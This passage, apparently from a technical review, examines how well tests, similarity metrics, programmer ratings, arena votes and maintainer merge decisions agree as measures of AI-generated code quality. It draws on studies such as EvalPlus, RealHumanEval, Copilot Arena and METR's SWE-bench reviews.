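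They found such inputs with a tool called EvalPlus, which works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and writes about 30 difficult inputs.
2. A program changes these inputs at random, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating part of a list, until there are about 1,000 more.
3. Explicit conditions, which Liu and colleagues wrote for 83 of the 164 problems, filter out invalid inputs.
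4. The candidate and a corrected reference run on every input, and any difference in output counts as a failure.

With the added tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of its 145 accepted solutions, or 14%, had been wrong. Some rankings changed too. ChatGPT had been level with one version of WizardCoder and ahead of Phind-CodeLlama, but it fell behind both. The quality of the tests mattered more than their number. With about 16 selected tests per problem, GPT-4's pass rate was 78.0%, close to the 76.2% with more than 700.

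Liu and colleagues also found errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution, which checks whether a date is valid, lacks a pair of brackets and therefore rejects 31 December. Similarity metrics give a perfect score to an exact copy of this faulty solution and a lower score to a copy that adds the missing brackets.

The software that runs the tests can also contain mistakes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) audits benchmarks that pair correct programs with deliberately faulty ones. For MBPP, the published checking script loaded the tests but never called them, so it accepted 252 faulty programs. Once the tests ran, all 252 failed, but so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct programs. In QuixBugs, another benchmark, 35 of 40 faulty programs passed the published tests.

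Tests for larger tasks can also pass incorrect code. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the model must write a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The project's developers wrote the tests to check their own solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches that passed all the developers' tests, often because a patch made additional changes that broke something else. Some of the tests also checked coding conventions, so test results sometimes depend on style. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and repaired the program that reads the test output. This exposed 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked, and changed 11 of the 45 places in its ranking.

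In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found many more errors by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then adding tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches by the 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests, about one in five. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first to fifth place.

A programmer might not judge all of these patches to be wrong. In one task from the web framework Django, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text, which matters only if somebody enters the password as a number. The developers' own patch includes the conversion, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the task does not mention it. Stricter tests can therefore enforce details that the description leaves open, even though Yu and colleagues tried to loosen tests that depended too closely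 on the developers' solution.

Java PathFinder also accepts some wrong programs, because it looks for errors in how threads interact and does not check whether a program does what the task requires. Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of the programs it had accepted and found 9 that were wrong. In one, two threads were supposed to share an object, but each created its own, so they could never conflict.

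Incomplete tests make metrics look worse than they are, but the effect is too small to explain the low correlations across programs. If 14% of the passing programs in Naik's study were actually wrong, as with GPT-4 on HumanEval, and their edit similarity was typical of wrong programs, the correlation between edit similarity and true correctness would be 0.21 instead of 0.186. If 30% were wrong, which is conceivable for MBPP with its three tests per problem, the correlation would be about 0.25.

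## Test results compared with programmers' ratings and choices

Researchers often use tests as the standard for judging similarity metrics, but programmers don't always agree with the tests. They rate nearly every program that passes its tests as useful, but also many that fail. When programmers choose between two models' outputs, the resulting rankings match test-based rankings only loosely, partly for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the code.

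### Ratings of accuracy, value and effort

Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*. They used five models' answers to 60 HumanEval problems. The models were two sizes of CodeGen, which is an open model, and three versions of Codex. They recruited 49 professional programmers from a large technology company, all with at least one to two years of Python experience. Of these, 61% had worked on a Python project in the past month, and 59% had never used an AI code-completion assistant such as GitHub Copilot.

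Each programmer judged 12 candidates. The screen showed the task description, the tests, the reference and the candidate, and the programmer answered three questions on five-point scales:

1. **Accuracy:** Do the two programs do the same thing? At this point the programmer did not know which one a model had written.
2. **Value:** How useful would the generated program be as a starting point? The scale ran from "would not even want to see" it to "would definitely accept it".
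3. **Effort:** How much work would it take to turn the generated program into a correct solution similar to the reference? A 5 meant none.

Dibia and colleagues excluded three participants who had answered very quickly and did worse than chance at recognising equivalent programs. This left 552 ratings of 290 programs. The Pearson correlations between the average ratings and the metrics were:

| | Accuracy | Effort | Value |
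|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Edit similarity | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

(The paper's text differs slightly from its chart, which is the source of these figures. It gives 0.62 for tests and value, and 0.48 for edit similarity and effort.)

Test results correlate better than any other metric with all three ratings. This includes effort, although edit similarity counts the changes needed to reach the reference. The correlation between test results and value is 0.61. Because only 77 of the 290 programs passed, the correlation with normally distributed ratings would be only about 0.74 even if every passing program were rated above every failing one.

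Some of the remaining gap comes from noise in the ratings. When two people rated the same program, they gave the same score half the time and were at most one point apart in three quarters of cases. The average difference was 0.89 points, so in the other quarter they must have been about 2.6 points apart on average, on a five-point scale.

The ratings of value correlated at 0.94 with effort and 0.87 with accuracy, and Dibia and colleagues conclude from this that saving effort matters to programmers at least as much as correctness. The evidence is weaker than the correlations make it appear, because the same person answered the questions about value and effort one after the other, and a program that is useful as a starting point almost by definition needs little work.

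### Why programmers valued failing programs

Only 2 of the 77 programs that passed had an average value below 3, the score for "somewhat useful". Of the 213 that failed, 90 (42%) scored 3 or more. More than half of the 165 programs that the raters found at least somewhat useful had therefore failed the tests.

One program for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests only because it lacked a call to `abs`, which removes a minus sign. Its edit similarity was 0.93, and programmers found it useful because they could see the fix at once. A failing program can also save a programmer from typing routine code, or hint at how to solve the problem.

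The 42% is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of the same models' output. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study cases where tests and edit similarity disagree, so they selected more of them. For the strongest Codex model, the two measures disagreed on 30% of all HumanEval problems but on about two thirds of the selected ones. The sample therefore contains unusually many failing programs that are nearly identical to the reference, and these are the easiest failures to repair.

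Edit similarity to the reference only partly helped to identify useful failing programs. Those with below-median similarity mostly had low ratings, but those with above-median similarity had ratings spread fairly evenly over the whole scale.

### A metric that combines tests and similarity

Dibia and colleagues used this pattern to build a combined metric:

$$\text{Combined}=\min(1,\ \text{Pass}+\text{edit similarity})$$

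Pass is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. A passing program therefore always scores 1, however unusual its code, and a failing one scores its edit similarity. When the task is to compute a mean, the correct `statistics.mean(xs)` scores 1 instead of 0.58, while the faulty `sum(xs) * len(xs)` still scores 0.96. That high score for a faulty program is appropriate in a measure of usefulness, but not in a measure of correctness.

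The combined metric's correlation with value was 0.70, about 14% higher than for tests alone. Its correlations with accuracy and effort rose to 0.72 and 0.71. Capping the metric at 1 seems to help, because the best possible weighted sum of test result and edit similarity, calculated from the published correlations, would reach only about 0.68. Programmers apparently care little about how closely a program resembles the reference once it works.

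The gain is unlikely to be pure chance. The Williams test gives a $t$ of about 4.5 if all 290 programs are treated as independent, and about 2.0, at the edge of significance, if only the 60 problems are. However, Dibia and colleagues designed the metric after looking at these ratings and did not test it on new ones. They also selected problems in a way that made tests and edit similarity disagree more than usual, which makes it easier for a combination to improve on either.

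Averaging the combined score over a benchmark can rank a model that passes fewer problems above one that passes more. Suppose one model passes half the problems and its failures have an average edit similarity of 0.4. Its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. Another model passes only 40%, but its failures have an average similarity of 0.6, so its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The second model scores higher, but it is the better choice only if somebody is going to repair its failures.

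### Programmers working with a model

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured whether models save programmers time, which ratings of finished programs don't show. It had 243 participants in the United States, 80% of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as possible, from a pool of 17. Some worked without a model. The others used one of seven models, through either automatic suggestions in the editor or a chat window. A task counted as complete when the participant's code passed hidden tests. The models did not receive the task description unless the participant typed it in.

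Participants without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model for the time difference, and lists the models from the lowest benchmark scores to the highest:

| | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 s | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 s | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 15% | 35% |
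| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 s | | |

Participants worked faster with models that had better benchmark scores, up to GPT-3.5, but only one reduction in time, of 78 seconds, was statistically significant. No model significantly changed the number of tasks participants completed. The GPT-4o group took part later than the others, so its members were not randomly assigned from the same pool of participants.

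Mozannar and colleagues suggest that further gains on benchmarks may bring little practical benefit. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7B version, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The 95% intervals for the two speed gains overlap widely (2.8% to 38.7% and −11.2% to 24.6%), so the difference between them could be due to chance.

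The study's other main conclusion is that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. The evidence comes mostly from CodeLlama 34B, which saved participants time although they accepted few of its suggestions and rated it the least helpful, at 3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the 7B version and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. But the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was not significant ($p=0.19$). The difference between CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 was highly significant, and for that pair the preferences agree with both the benchmark and the time saved.

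Participants' comments point to reasons for disliking CodeLlama 34B that a benchmark would not detect. More than half of those who commented on its autocomplete suggestions complained that the suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as replies from CodeLlama 7B and GPT-3.5.

Models seemed to speed up data manipulation by 26.3% and changes to existing code by 17.1%, but participants were 11.4% slower on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. A model's score for solving such problems on its own may therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps a person solve them.

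### Accepted and kept suggestions

Companies that offer code completion can observe far more programmers than any experiment can. Their most common measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, found a rate of 27% and a clear link between usage measures and how productive developers felt. It also notes the limitation that acceptance may be an incomplete measure of productivity.

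Published acceptance rates vary too much to rank models. They include 10% for Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, 11.3% in the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues and about 38% for Python in *Full Line Code Completion* (2024). The tools differ in the length and timing of their suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues found that participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it, so a tool that waits for requests would have a higher rate with the same model.

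Pressing a key to accept a suggestion is also a weak endorsement, because programmers often accept code to see it properly formatted, then delete it or check it later. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) therefore counts a suggestion as accepted only if the user changes less than half of it, and reports an acceptance rate of 49.1% by this definition. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) mainly measures the share of all written characters that came from completions. It also counts explicit cancellations, such as pressing the escape key, because they are more likely to signal frustration than continuing to type.

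A rejected suggestion may still have helped, for example by reminding the programmer of a function's name. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) makes this point and cites Mozannar and others, who found that optimising for acceptance leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions.

Whether programmers keep the code may be more informative than whether they accept it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the program, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B survived more often than those from CodeLlama 7B, which matches the time savings better than the acceptance rates do. But participants accepted only 5% of CodeLlama 34B's suggestions. If they picked only the best ones, even a poor model could have a high survival rate.

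### Votes between two outputs

In a coding arena, users see the outputs of two models for the same request and choose the better one. Both arenas below turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows two completions, one above the other, while people do their own work. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a website that runs both models' programs, so that voters can try them out and edit them. Both compared their rankings with test-based benchmarks and with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chat replies:

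| | Copilot Arena | BigCodeArena |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 11,604 | 4,731 |
| Models | 10 | 10 |
| Voters | 1,642 users of the extension | Website visitors and 15 recruited volunteers |
| What voters judged | Code in their own editor | Code and the running program |
| Spearman correlation with test-based rankings | −0.15 to 0.10 (three benchmarks) | 0.43 (BigCodeBench) |
| Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, coding | 0.62 | 0.68 |

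This evidence is too weak to show that votes are nearly unrelated to test results unless voters can run the code. With ten models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.69, and the difference between 0.10 and 0.43 could easily be due to chance. The two arenas also covered different models and tasks.

The models in Copilot Arena also had very similar ratings. The strongest had a $\beta$ of 0.07 and the weakest −0.15, which means that the strongest would beat the weakest in only 55% of votes. Five models in the middle were within 0.03 of each other, so their order is very uncertain, and the rank correlation partly depends on that order.

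The gaps are small partly because users chose the upper completion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues placed the models at random, so this did not favour any of them, but it diluted the differences. If some users always took the upper completion and the rest judged only by quality, 72% of votes would carry no information about the models, and the best model would beat the worst in about 70% of the remaining votes. Chi and colleagues doubt that users chose automatically, because the median time to accept was 6 seconds for the upper completion and 9 seconds for the lower one. Even so, a completion's position clearly influenced the vote far more than the model that wrote it.

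Voters also preferred longer completions, and there was weaker evidence that they preferred faster models. Correcting for length and speed changed some places in the middle of the ranking but left the top and bottom groups the same.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement with benchmarks. Algorithm design, which benchmarks favour, made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena, and most requests asked the model to fill a gap in existing code. Chi and colleagues tested nine of the ten models on a version of HumanEval with such gaps. The Spearman correlation between the votes and each model's best pass rate with their prompting method is about 0.4, calculated from the published tables. That is higher than for any of the three general benchmarks, though nine models are too few to be sure of the difference.

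BigCodeArena's votes are fairly consistent. Two experts with more than five years of experience ran the programs from 470 of the conversations and cast their own votes without seeing the original ones. They agreed with the original voters in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72), and with each other in 83.2%. They disagreed mostly when both programs worked but handled input or errors differently.

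Users can vote consistently and still miss errors. They spent 30 seconds or less on a program's interface in 72% of the recorded sessions in which they tried it out. That is long enough to notice a broken button or an ugly page, but usually not to find a fault that occurs only with unusual input. Appearance also mattered to many of these users, as web design accounted for 36% of requests. One user who had asked for an event planner called its interface boring and requested more emojis and brighter colours. An ordinary test would not measure whether the model had satisfied that request.

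### Tests or ratings as the standard

The argument for tests is that people are unreliable judges of correctness when they only read code. Zhuo and colleagues cite studies from 1990 to 2024 to support this and designed their arena on that premise. Raters in the study by Dibia and colleagues had the unusual advantage of seeing the tests and a correct solution, but their accuracy ratings still correlated at only 0.66 with the test results. Raters' mistakes explain only part of the disagreement, since the five-point scale allowed partial credit and HumanEval's original tests accept some wrong programs. Still, a rater who overlooks a bug may call a program useful even though it would cause trouble later, while a test that covers the bug produces the same result every time.

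The argument for ratings is that tests measure only part of what users want. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took existing benchmark problems and added instructions about style, structure and documentation, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. Programs could automatically check whether a model followed the instructions. Across 31 models, a score that combined test results with instruction following agreed better with the models' coding ratings in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) than either did alone.

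Tests alone may separate strong models poorly because the models' pass rates are so similar. Seven of the leading models in that study solved between 46.5% and 52.3% of the problems in BigCodeBench, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven. Zhong and colleagues found that, among advanced models, instruction following explained the ratings on realistic programming tasks better than test results did. The people who voted in the arena had not given these particular instructions, so the instruction score may partly reflect a more general ability to do what users ask.

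Tests and programmers' judgements suit different purposes. Thorough tests are the right way to judge whether a program is correct, and a high rating is no reason to overrule a valid failure. Whether a program is useful depends on what happens to it next. The programmers who valued failing code were judging it as a starting point to repair themselves. If nobody will check or edit the program, a missing call to `abs` is simply a bug, and the test result is the better guide. For a web page or a game, much of what users want is hard to write down as a test, so the judgement of people who have run the program is better evidence.

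## Readability, maintainability and acceptance in code review

If a program stays in use, other people will have to read and change it. It should therefore be readable and also maintainable, meaning that somebody can change it without breaking it. Reviewers in shared projects consider both qualities before they accept new code. Tests measure neither, because they check only what the program does when it runs. Similarity to a reference program does not measure them directly either, since a candidate can be written quite differently from a readable reference and be just as easy to follow.

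### How raters judge readability

Most studies ask people to rate short pieces of code on a five-point scale from unreadable to readable, often without defining readability. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, describe it as a subjective and mostly implicit judgement of how easy code is to understand. In an early study, Buse and Weimer had 120 computer science students rate 100 Java snippets, then trained a model to predict the average ratings from features such as structure and comments. Its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with those averages. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu later predicted the same ratings more accurately using only the number of lines, the variety of the tokens, and a measure of size based on operators and operands. Models like these score code without comparing it to a reference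 program.

Raters agreed with each other only moderately. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the early studies, one person's ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average of all raters. Buse and Weimer's model therefore correlated more strongly with the average than a typical person did. However, the model had been trained to predict the average, and one person's ratings contain noise that cancels out in the average, so this result doesn't mean that the model judged readability better than people do.

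Agreement about AI-generated code was lower still in the first of the two studies by Sergeyuk and colleagues. They interviewed 15 developers and identified 12 aspects of readability, such as naming, nesting, length and how clear the code's goal is. Then 390 programmers rated 120 Java programs by ChatGPT. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.14. Most existing readability models correlated only weakly with these ratings.

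In the second study, ten Java developers at JetBrains all rated the same 30 programs. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how reliable ratings are, was 0.78. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that agreement was higher because the developers had all worked on a shared codebase and had each rated every program.

A simpler explanation may be that 0.78 is the reliability of the ten-person average, not of a single rater. An intraclass correlation can describe either, and the paper does not specify which. If it describes the average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single developer a reliability of only 0.26. This would match the early studies, because a rater with that reliability should have a correlation of about √0.26, or 0.51, with the average of a large group. The colleagues would then have agreed little better than the students did. In that case, even a perfect metric could be expected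 to reach a correlation of only 0.51 with one developer's ratings, compared with 0.88 for the average of ten.

The developers agreed more about how well the code separates its functions (intraclass correlation 0.81) and about nesting (0.80) than about naming (0.67) or whether the code uses familiar patterns (0.53). The correlation was −0.03 for the visual balance of the coloured text, possibly because the developers did not understand the question.

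### Similarity scores and readability ratings

No published study appears to compare BLEU or CodeBLEU directly with readability ratings of generated code. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 study in which 43 people rated how well they understood short Python answers. Most text metrics were weakly to moderately related to those ratings, but a one-line answer is much easier to understand than a longer program. Combining existing studies would not fill the gap either. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found the evidence fragmented, with different datasets and measures of quality.

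We can expect text metrics to agree only weakly with programmers' judgements of readability, because a better name lowers the score if it differs from the reference. In the function for the mean, renaming `xs` to `values` lowers BLEU from 1 to 0.39, though many programmers would find the new name clearer. Naming was among the aspects most strongly correlated with readability in the JetBrains ratings.

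Reference solutions are also not especially readable. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compares generated programs with human solutions to the same tasks and finds their readability generally comparable, with a slight advantage for the generated code in many settings. If references are no more readable than candidates, a candidate does not become more readable by resembling them.

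### Correctness and automatic quality scores

Passing tests seems nearly unrelated to readability, at least in translated code. *SEDCoT* (2026) uses a language model to translate COBOL, an old business language, into C. The researchers grouped the translations by the share of tests they passed, in 20-percentage-point bands, and found that readability was largely independent of correctness. For example, a translation can clearly reproduce the original program's structure and still contain a wrong calculation.

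The correlation of 0.075 in *Benchmarking the Titans* looks like similar evidence, but no person rated the code in that study. Its quality score is computed automatically, as the average of five parts:

$$\text{Quality}=100\cdot\frac{\text{correctness}+\text{complexity}+\text{nesting}+\text{style}+\text{professionalism}}{5}$$

Correctness is the share of test checks that a program passes. Complexity is based on the number of independent paths through the code, and nesting on how deeply loops and conditions sit inside each other, with simpler code scoring higher. Style depends on C# naming conventions, and professionalism on documentation comments and checks for missing values. (Another passage in the paper lists running speed as the fifth part instead.)

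Correctness is one of the five parts of the quality score, which raises the correlation. The printed figures suggest that correctness had a standard deviation of about 12 points out of 100. If the other four parts were unrelated to correctness, a correlation of 0.075 would require the quality score to have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is implausible for scores that average 39. Correct programs therefore probably did slightly worse on the other four parts.

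We can learn little from the data about how correctness and quality are related, because the tasks were easy and only 16 of the 340 programs counted as failures. With so few failures, even a normally distributed quality score that ranked every failing program below every passing one would have a correlation of only about 0.46 with passing.

It is also unclear whether programmers would agree with the quality score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simplest code, with about half the complexity of GPT-4's and the least nesting, but had the lowest average quality score of the four models. The researchers leave setting the score's weights with experts' help to future work. They also found that different models' complexity values for the same task correlated at 0.63 to 0.69, so about two thirds of the variation came from the task. This makes complexity a fair measure only for comparing programs that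 solve the same problem.

### Following instructions about style

Some of what reviewers want can be written as rules that a computer can check, like the instructions in SWE-IF, which Zhong and colleagues first released as *Vibe Checker*. They started from more than 800 rules in Ruff, a tool that checks Python code for style and common mistakes, and added some instructions about documentation. After removing overlapping rules and most of those that a model followed more than 90% of the time, they had 30 instructions on style, program logic, documentation, error handling and the use of libraries.

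Models often failed to follow every instruction when given several. With five instructions in a single request, the best model followed all of them in 46.8% of the realistic programming tasks. None of the instructions asked for the code to behave differently, but adding them reduced the share of these tasks in which the code passed the tests by an average of 5.8%, or 9.3% when the instructions arrived one at a time as edits.

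To combine test results with instruction following, Zhong and colleagues computed

$$\text{Score}=\alpha\cdot\text{instruction following}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{test result}$$

and looked for the weight $\alpha$ that gave the highest correlation with the models' arena ratings, which are based on more than 800,000 votes. For realistic tasks, it was 0.4 for Pearson's $r$ and 0.7 for Spearman's $\rho$. For programming contest problems, test results alone agreed with the votes better than instruction following alone did.

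The best mixture was bound to do at least as well as either part, because Zhong and colleagues chose its weight using the same ratings they evaluated it on. They report a clear gain, but the large difference between 0.4 and 0.7 leaves the right weight uncertain. The voters were also choosing between chat answers, not reviewing code they would have to maintain.

### Developers' reviews of a complete project

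In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) asked developers to review complete programs with several parts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 each made three attempts at a university assignment that involved comparing the DNA of several species, building a family tree from the results, and grouping similar species. The models received 14 fixed prompts and no starting code. The prompts also asked for clean code with documentation and adjustable settings.

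Seven of the nine programs did not run at first. One of the researchers fixed errors that were obvious from the error messages, then ran seven tests on the programs' output. No program passed more than five, partly because the prompts were ambiguous. The prompts required a score "for each pair of species", for example, and some programs also compared a species with itself.

The developers reviewed one program from each model. Their questionnaire had 14 statements, which they rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six were about structure, such as whether names reflect their purpose and whether the code is needlessly complicated. Five were about comments and documentation, and three about how easy the code would be to use, change and test. At the end, the developers chose the program that they would prefer to work on:

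| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran without repair, of 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests passed by the reviewed program, of 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Errors found when first running it | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Developers who chose it, of 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The most popular program had the most errors and passed the fewest tests. Nobody chose the GPT-4.1 program, which the developers criticised for poor comments, a chaotic structure and settings written directly into the code. SonarQube, a widely used tool for checking code quality, gave all nine programs the same top grade for security, reliability and maintainability.

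Ten respondents are too few to show that developers prefer Claude's program to DeepSeek's. If developers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as six to four would occur about 75% of the time. Nobody chose GPT-4.1's program, which is less likely to be due to chance. If all three programs were equally attractive, there would be a 1.7% chance that none of the ten chose a given one. But this result doesn't show how developers would judge GPT-4.1's other programs.

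It is also not certain which programs the developers saw. Szych and Schwerk write that they selected the attempt from each model that passed the most tests, using quality scores to break ties. According to their table, this rule would select GPT-4.1's first attempt, which ran without repair, and Claude's third, which passed three tests. But they name GPT-4.1's second attempt and Claude's first, which are the ones in the table above. Whichever programs they saw, developers most often chose the one that passed the fewest tests.

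### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In open-source projects, contributors submit changes as pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the shared code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared this decision with test results.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it was, including the four that passed the tests. The problems were:

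| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in passing code as in failing code, though four programs are too few for a reliable comparison. The reviewers estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. These estimates are rough, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. They also did not assess any human submissions by the same standard, so it is unclear how strict they were.

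METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with actual maintainers and a control group. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had really merged in the past. They were not told who had written a patch, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, a problem that had affected 14 of the 15 submissions in 2025. The agents' percentages below are calculated from METR's averages:

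| | Agents' patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer would merge | about 39% | 68% |
| At least 80% of the way to a mergeable patch | about 59% | 85% |

Maintainers rejected about 61% of the agents' patches that passed the tests, but also 32% of the human patches. METR adjusts for the human rejections by dividing the agents' merge rate by the human rate of 68%. After this adjustment, about 57% of the agents' passing patches were mergeable, and METR summarises this as roughly half not being merged. Across all tasks, including those where the agents failed the tests, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

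The larger study makes the 2025 result less surprising. If reviewers accepted 39% of passing patches, they would reject four in a row about 14% of the time, even without the requirement to write tests.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. Poor quality included wordy code and disregard for the project's standards. The reasons changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional passing patches for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4.

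Some rejections were for faults that better tests could have caught, so style explains only part of the gap between test results and review decisions. The gap may also be easier to close than it looks, because the agents had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may also do better.

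METR's data give only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Reviewers' decisions as a standard

In METR's study, maintainers rejected 15 of 47 human patches that had previously been merged. Standards may have changed since the original decision, different maintainers may want different things, or the same person might decide differently on another day. The study cannot separate these explanations because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. Scikit-learn was the only project with two maintainers in the study, and they divided the patches between them.

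The adjustment for the human patches depends on which explanation is right. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as good patches from people, and never accept a bad one. If they accepted a tenth of the bad patches, 50% of the patches that passed would be mergeable, instead of 57%. The control group also has only 47 patches, so the 95% interval for the human merge rate runs from 54% to 80%, which puts the adjusted share for agents between 49% and 72%. METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty.

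In other respects the maintainers were fairly consistent. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections must have been over small problems. They also did not become stricter or more lenient after seeing several patches for the same task ($p=0.67$). A rating of how much work remains may therefore be a better standard than a yes-or-no decision, which can depend on a detail.

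The gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates also varied by project, at 18 percentage points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences could reflect the projects' standards or how strict the individual reviewers were.

Reviewers can disagree without anyone being mistaken. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) separates differences in taste from inconsistency. A developer who prefers short names to descriptive ones may disagree with most colleagues but still apply a clear standard, which a metric could learn. A developer who calls one snippet readable and a very similar one unreadable is inconsistent, so a metric could not learn to predict their judgements.

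Merge decisions on real projects are even harder to interpret than those in an experiment, because a maintainer may reject good code because it duplicates other work, or may never review it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) began their study, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, with the hypothesis that whether an agent's pull request is merged does not reliably reflect what the agent can do.

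Tests can also reject valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and a check of 31 such patches for 27 tasks found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But OpenAI, explaining why it no longer uses SWE-bench Verified, describes a task whose tests require a specifically named function that the solution does not need, so many valid solutions fail.

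How far one can trust a rejection depends on the reason for it. If a maintainer says a patch breaks other code, a failing test can confirm it. A complaint about wordy code is harder to check, and a second maintainer might not share it. If two maintainers reviewed the same patches independently, their rate of agreement would show how closely any metric could be expected to match their decisions.

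## Scores from trained models and prompted language models

Unlike a similarity formula, a language model can try to judge a program as a reviewer does, by working out what the program does and comparing that with the task. Some researchers train a small model to score programs, while others give a general-purpose model the same instructions as human raters. Much of the evidence again comes from the helpfulness ratings for CoNaLa's one-line Python answers.

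### A model trained to predict test results

Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CodeScore*, wanted to estimate test results without running the program. They proceeded as follows:

1. Take programming problems with a description, at least one reference and, on average, more than 20 programs by models such as Codex.
2. Create more than 100 test inputs per problem and get the correct outputs from the reference.
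3. Run every program, and record the share of tests it passes and whether it runs at all.
4. Give UniXcoder, a small model that had already learned from large amounts of code, a program together with the description, the reference or both. Train it to predict the two recorded results.

For each program, training minimises

$$(\text{CodeScore}-\text{share of tests passed})^2-\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer about whether the program runs.

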